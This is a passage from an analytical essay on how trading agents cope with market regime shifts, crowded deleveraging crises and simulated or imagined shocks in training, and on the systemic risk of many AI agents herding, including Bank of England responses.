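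Adding the regime to the state makes the rules fixed again, but the data must then cover the regime as well. Let μ(z) be the regime's share of the whole record. While the market stays in regime z, the agent spends all its time there, so the largest ratio is at least

1/μ(z).

The ratio is at least 50 for a regime that makes up one-fiftieth of the record, and infinite for one that has never occurred. In the latter case, the record cannot show whether buying in that regime is profitable.

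A finite ratio can also be misleading. If a regime fills a tenth of a 20-year record, the ratio may be only 10, but those two years may be one episode with one cause. The agent must also recognise the regime while it lasts. Suppose a strategy's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, and its average daily return drops from a gain of 0.05% to a loss of 0.05%. Detecting that drop at two standard errors takes about 400 trading days, so an agent that keeps learning may adapt only after it has taken much of the loss.

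### The Lucas critique

The regime changes described so far happen to the agent, but the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a change in policy can itself cause one. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. A government might have concluded that it could reduce unemployment by letting inflation rise. But workers and firms set wages and prices according to the inflation they expect. Once they expected more inflation, the relationship broke down, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. The Lucas critique is that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

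A trading strategy can become less profitable as more traders use it. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy that each day buys the shares that did worst the day before and bets against those that did best. Before trading costs, it earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but 0.13% in 2007. If many traders buy yesterday's losers, the rebound comes sooner and there is less left to earn.

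In a market, the transition probabilities of a decision process are P(s′ | s, a, m) rather than P(s′ | s, a), where m stands for the rules that other participants follow. The historical record comes from the old m. If a new policy spreads widely, or if others learn to exploit it, m changes to one that no record can contain, because nobody has used the policy before. A small trader with a private strategy can mostly ignore this, but a large fund cannot, and neither can the makers of an agent that thousands of people use.

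Lucas's followers looked for something more stable than correlations between prices. Rawat describes an "inference culture" in economics, in which researchers try to recover people's preferences, beliefs and constraints from data. They can then use these to calculate how people would respond to a rule those people have never faced. This is a version of the argument from shared structure, and it works if the underlying behaviour is stable and can be learned.

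### New triggers and familiar mechanisms

People who think crises resemble one another start from constraints of this kind. Suppose a fund has 100 of its investors' money and 400 of borrowed money, so it holds assets worth 500, and its lenders will not let it hold more than five times its own capital. If the assets lose 5%, they are worth 475 and the fund's capital is 75. It may now hold only 375, so it has to sell 100, or 21% of what it owns. The calculation is the same whether the cause is a pandemic, a war or a bank failure. The effects then spread:

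1. The fund's sales lower prices, so other borrowers have to sell too.
2. Dealers who normally buy from sellers cut back as their own losses mount, so each sale moves prices further.
3. Sellers raise cash from whatever they can still sell, and unrelated assets fall together.

In a clear case from August 2007, Khandani and Lo's strategy lost 6.85% in three days, although the broad stock market ended that week slightly higher. A fund with eight dollars of positions for every dollar of investors' money would have lost about a quarter of that money. Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, probably to raise cash or reduce risk, and that this hurt every fund with similar holdings. On the fourth day the strategy gained 5.92%.

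A model trained only on share prices had no good way to foresee this, because the danger came from how many other funds held the same shares with borrowed money, and that part of the state was missing from the price data. But the same mechanism had operated in 1998, when heavily indebted investors with similar positions were forced to sell as the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed.

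The March 2020 crash had a trigger with no recent precedent. Governments closed much of the world economy to slow a pandemic, and US share prices fell by about a third in under five weeks. As in earlier crises, some investors were forced to sell, buyers were scarce, and correlations rose. In mid-March investors even sold US government bonds, which usually gain in a panic, until the Federal Reserve bought them on a huge scale.

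More recent episodes fit the same pattern. After war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, hedge funds unwound positions that many of them shared. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), they cut their net borrowing against British government bonds by 21%, or £19 billion, which amplified the rise in some bond yields. In autumn 2026, hedge funds added to a rise in French yields by reducing their debts, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

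The British bond market also shows that the main sellers can change from one crisis to the next. In autumn 2022, the forced selling came from pension funds' investment strategies. Regulators then required these strategies to keep larger reserves of liquid assets, and in March 2026 they held up well while hedge funds sold. An agent that had learned from 2022 to watch pension funds would have watched the wrong sellers in 2026. The Bank's committee advises firms to test themselves against "a breakdown in historical correlations".

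Recurring mechanisms therefore help an agent only if the same action is right each time, and often it is not. In August 2007 the best response was to hold on, because prices rebounded within days. An agent that had learned this and bought early in March 2020 would have faced weeks of further losses. One that had learned from earlier crashes to move into government bonds would have owned something that others were also selling. The lesson that carries over is to avoid debts that could force a sale, because this does not require predicting what will trigger a crisis, who will sell or how long it will last. It limits losses, but an agent cannot use it to decide when to buy or sell.

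### Testing agents on the March 2020 crash

Villamarín Díaz and Guerrero-Mosquera also tested their five algorithms on the crash. They ran each experiment 100 times and reported the median run. No agent beat buy-and-hold, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.224, and the worst agent's was −0.580. They conclude that none of the agents adapted or took preventive measures.

The agents' failure is weak evidence of how crashes affect learning agents in general. The reward was +1 for a profit and −1 for a loss of any size, so a loss of 10% counted the same as a loss of 0.1%. This reward gives an agent no incentive to prepare for a crash, even if its training data contains several. The test also covered only one share for one month. If the ratios are annual, a single month of data gives each a standard error of about 3.5, far more than the differences between the strategies. Every strategy lost money,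 so the agents did not do well, but the ranking of the strategies could easily be due to chance.

### Training on simulated bubbles

A simulator can supply many more crises. *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2023) used one to vary how many price bubbles an agent met in training. The simulated market had a single stock, and its traders followed fixed rules. Fifty knew roughly what the stock was worth and traded towards that value, 500 traded at random, and eight followed recent price trends. Five "herding" traders caused the bubbles by chasing trends with orders that the market filled at any price. After 12,000 seconds of each trading day, the simulator stopped the herding traders from trading, and the bubble burst.

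The researchers trained five agents, with bubbles in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their training runs, and tested each one in 1,000 runs with new bubbles. The table compares the 0% and 100% agents.

| | No bubbles in training | Bubbles in every training run |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit, as a share of starting cash | 44.6% | 98.8% |
| Average gap between price and true value in a bubble | 7,936 | 6,366 |
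| Average length of a bubble | 4,084 seconds | 3,029 seconds |

An agent trained without bubbles bought when others were buying. In one example it doubled the bubble's size and lost heavily when the price collapsed. The agent trained entirely on bubbles sold during the same rise, kept the price within 1% of the share's true value and made a large profit. Both agents' results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of the first agent's profit was 275% of its starting cash, and the other agents' figures were similar. But each agent had 1,000 runs, and the difference in average profit is too large to be due to chance.

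This is good evidence that experiencing rare events changes what an agent learns and can help it in new examples of the same event. It does not show that the agent could handle a new kind of bubble, because all the bubbles came from the same herding traders and burst within a day. A real bubble can last for years and ruin traders who bet against it too early. Every test run also used the bubble settings, so the experiment does not measure what the cautious agent gives up in quiet markets.

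Zhu and colleagues suggest that learning from experience could itself produce a cycle in which traders who remember a crash suppress the next bubble, and bubbles return as the memory fades. An agent that firms keep retraining on recent data could forget crashes in the same way after several calm years.

### Training on imagined shocks

Scenario-Context Rollout, the method that Bendatu and Lu published in February 2026, stays closer to real markets. The agent works through actual price history but also learns from imagined returns:

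1. The program looks for days of unusual stress in the training data and groups them by their economic causes, such as a jump in the oil price.
2. On each day of the replay, it finds earlier days with similar conditions.
3. From these it produces a set of plausible returns for the next day, all assets together.
4. The agent's reward depends on how its portfolio would do across the whole set, with a penalty for the worst outcomes and smaller payoffs for taking risk when stress is high.

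Bendatu and Lu trained the agents on US data from 2009 to 2017, validated them on 2018 and 2019, and tested them on 2020 to 2023, which includes the pandemic crash and the inflation shock of 2021–22. They repeated the test on 31 sets of 10 to 20 assets. The table gives median Sharpe ratios for an equal split of the money and for three agents.

| Assets | Equal split | Trained on history | Trained on resampled history | Trained on imagined shocks |
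|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile shares | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.598 | 0.782 |
| Stable shares | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.641 |
| Mixed shares | 0.444 | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.900 |
| Market and sector funds | 0.508 | 0.492 | 0.496 | 1.004 |

An ordinary agent trained on nine years of history did no better than an equal split among the assets. Shuffling recent history to create new scenarios did not help either. Across all the asset sets, training on imagined shocks raised the median Sharpe ratio by 76% compared with ordinary training, and reduced the largest peak-to-trough fall from 38.1% to 17.9%.

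The imagined shocks account for only part of this improvement. When Bendatu and Lu added them without the method's other parts, the largest fall shrank to 18.1%, but the Sharpe ratio rose only from 0.457 to 0.506. Most of the further rise to 0.805 came from extra penalties and a change in how the agent estimates future value. For volatile shares, the new agent reduced risk but also gave up a large part of the gains, so it earned less relative to its largest loss than the ordinary agent did, with a ratio of 0.699 against 1.127.

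March 2020 shows the method's limits most clearly. The program found no match for it among the shocks in its training data, so it flagged it as new and resampled the most similar days it had instead. The agent still lost less than the others in the crash. On an average day, the changes in the agent's portfolio weights added up to only about half a per cent of the portfolio. If it kept to that rate during the five weeks of the crash, it could not have moved much money, so most of the protection must have come from what it already held. This supports the narrow lesson from earlier crises that limiting risk beforehand works even when the trigger is new.

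Nobody observed the imagined outcomes, which causes a problem in training. Suppose the market rose slightly on some day in 2014 and the program substitutes an imagined 8% crash. The agent's reward reflects the crash, but the next day in the record is calm, so the agent learns that a crash means one bad day with no later consequences. Bendatu and Lu prove that mixing imagined rewards with recorded next states generally produces wrong value estimates for the imagined world. As a remedy, they also calculate the state that would have followed the average imagined return, and give it and the recorded state equal weight when estimating future value.

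The remedy is incomplete because averaging the imagined outcomes can hide a crash. If one outcome in ten is a fall of 20% and the other nine are gains of 1%, the average is a loss of only 1.1%, and the state that follows does not look like a crash. The results also vary oddly with the weight on the imagined state. For volatile shares, weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gave Sharpe ratios of 0.736, 0.529, 0.782, 0.518 and 0.563. The theory predicts a single smooth optimum, so differences of about 0.2 may be noise.

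Four years of testing is also short. A Sharpe ratio measured over four years has a standard error of about 0.5. If two portfolios have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios is about 0.3, close to the overall gain of 0.35. The 31 asset sets are not independent tests, since they all went through the same four years. It is encouraging that the method improved results in all four groups, but we can learn only from new crises whether its imagined shocks resemble real ones.

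### Language models as traders

Language models learn from much more than price data, including accounts of crashes that happened long before electronic trading. This could help them recognise familiar mechanisms, but it also makes ordinary backtests nearly useless. A model trained on news from 2020 has already been given the outcome of that year's crash, so a fair test has to use events from after its training.

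Live results are few and small. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* follows Jake Nesler, a software engineer who taught Anthropic's Claude his own approach to trading and gave it a simulated $100,000 account. The agent gained about 7% in 30 days, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 4.5%, but at times it was down by as much as 22%. With swings that large, a lead of 2.5 percentage points could easily be luck. Nesler also gave the agent about $30 of real money for a prediction market, where people bet on future events. It won about 60% of its bets on the price of Bitcoin but eventually lost all the money.

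The agent kept returning to large, well-known companies, and Nesler had to push it repeatedly towards riskier trades. The newspaper attributes this to the large amount of cautious financial advice in the model's training text. This habit may protect one user in a crash, but if many people's agents have it, they will tend to hold the same stocks.

### When many agents fail together

A policy that is safe for one fund may be dangerous if many funds follow it. Suppose each of 20 funds has a 5% chance of selling heavily in a given month. If they decide independently, the chance that at least ten do so in the same month is about one in 90 million. If they all use the same policy and the same data, they sell together, and the chance is 5%. No fund can discover this by testing its own agent, because that agent's chance of selling is 5% in both cases.

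When many funds sell at once, each also loses more than a backtest shows. Halperin and colleagues use a simple model in which each lot of shares traded moves the price by one tick. With lots of 100 shares and ticks of one cent, a fund that sells 1,000 shares alone moves the price by 10 cents and loses $100. If 100 funds each sell 1,000 shares at once, the price moves by $10 and each fund loses $10,000.

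In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises*, Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann use a game theory model to argue for concern about AI. A fund that expects others to sell does best to sell first, so a crisis can begin because everyone expects one. They argue that AI worsens the financial system's existing weaknesses, namely debt, scarce liquidity and poor information about who owes what. AI systems learn from the same data and react quickly, so crises become faster and more severe. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to build their own AI systems and set up emergency lending that starts automatically.

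The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee takes the possibility seriously but does not think it has happened yet. In the record of its March 2026 meeting, published in April, the committee found little evidence that firms used advanced AI in their core trading and investment decisions. Firms considered it too hard to interpret and predict. The committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly, and noted that a firm choosing an agent has little reason to consider the harm that sharper market movements would do to everyone else. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, said in June that agents that respond in the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

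Adoption has continued since. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey of financial firms in which 46% had agents that could take actions within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Surveys of firms also leave out individuals. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist with no trading experience describes building an agent that trades prediction markets around the clock, and argues that thousands of similar agents use the same few language models. So far this is more a warning than a finding, because prediction markets are small and agents built on one model can still differ in their data, instructions and how much risk they take.

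The best reply to these worries is that shared training does not make traders fail together. In August 2007, March 2020 and March 2026, funds with similar positions and borrowed money sold at the same time, and advanced AI played no part. If debt is the main cause, limits on debt are the main remedy, and they work whether the trader is a person or a program. The pension strategies that failed in 2022 and held up in 2026 support this. Traders also have a reason to differ, because a strategy earns less as others copy it. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent with enough experience of bubbles can calm a market by trading against them.

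The reply shows that collective failures can happen without AI, but AI could still add to the danger. The incentive to differ did not prevent the collective failure of August 2007, when many funds had crowded into strategies whose profits were already shrinking. Zhu and colleagues tested only one learning agent at a time, among traders with fixed rules, so their result does not show what a market full of such agents would do. Limits on debt would reduce the harm from both human and AI herds, but agents that react within seconds would leave authorities less time to respond. The Bank is therefore considering market-wide switches that could restrict or stop trading.

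The Bank is also studying the problem in Project Logos, a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements in which AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. Researchers can create as many crises as they like and find out which designs lead agents to herd. The results will apply to real markets only if the simulated agents resemble the ones firms eventually deploy, which will have learned from a market that already contains many agents like them.
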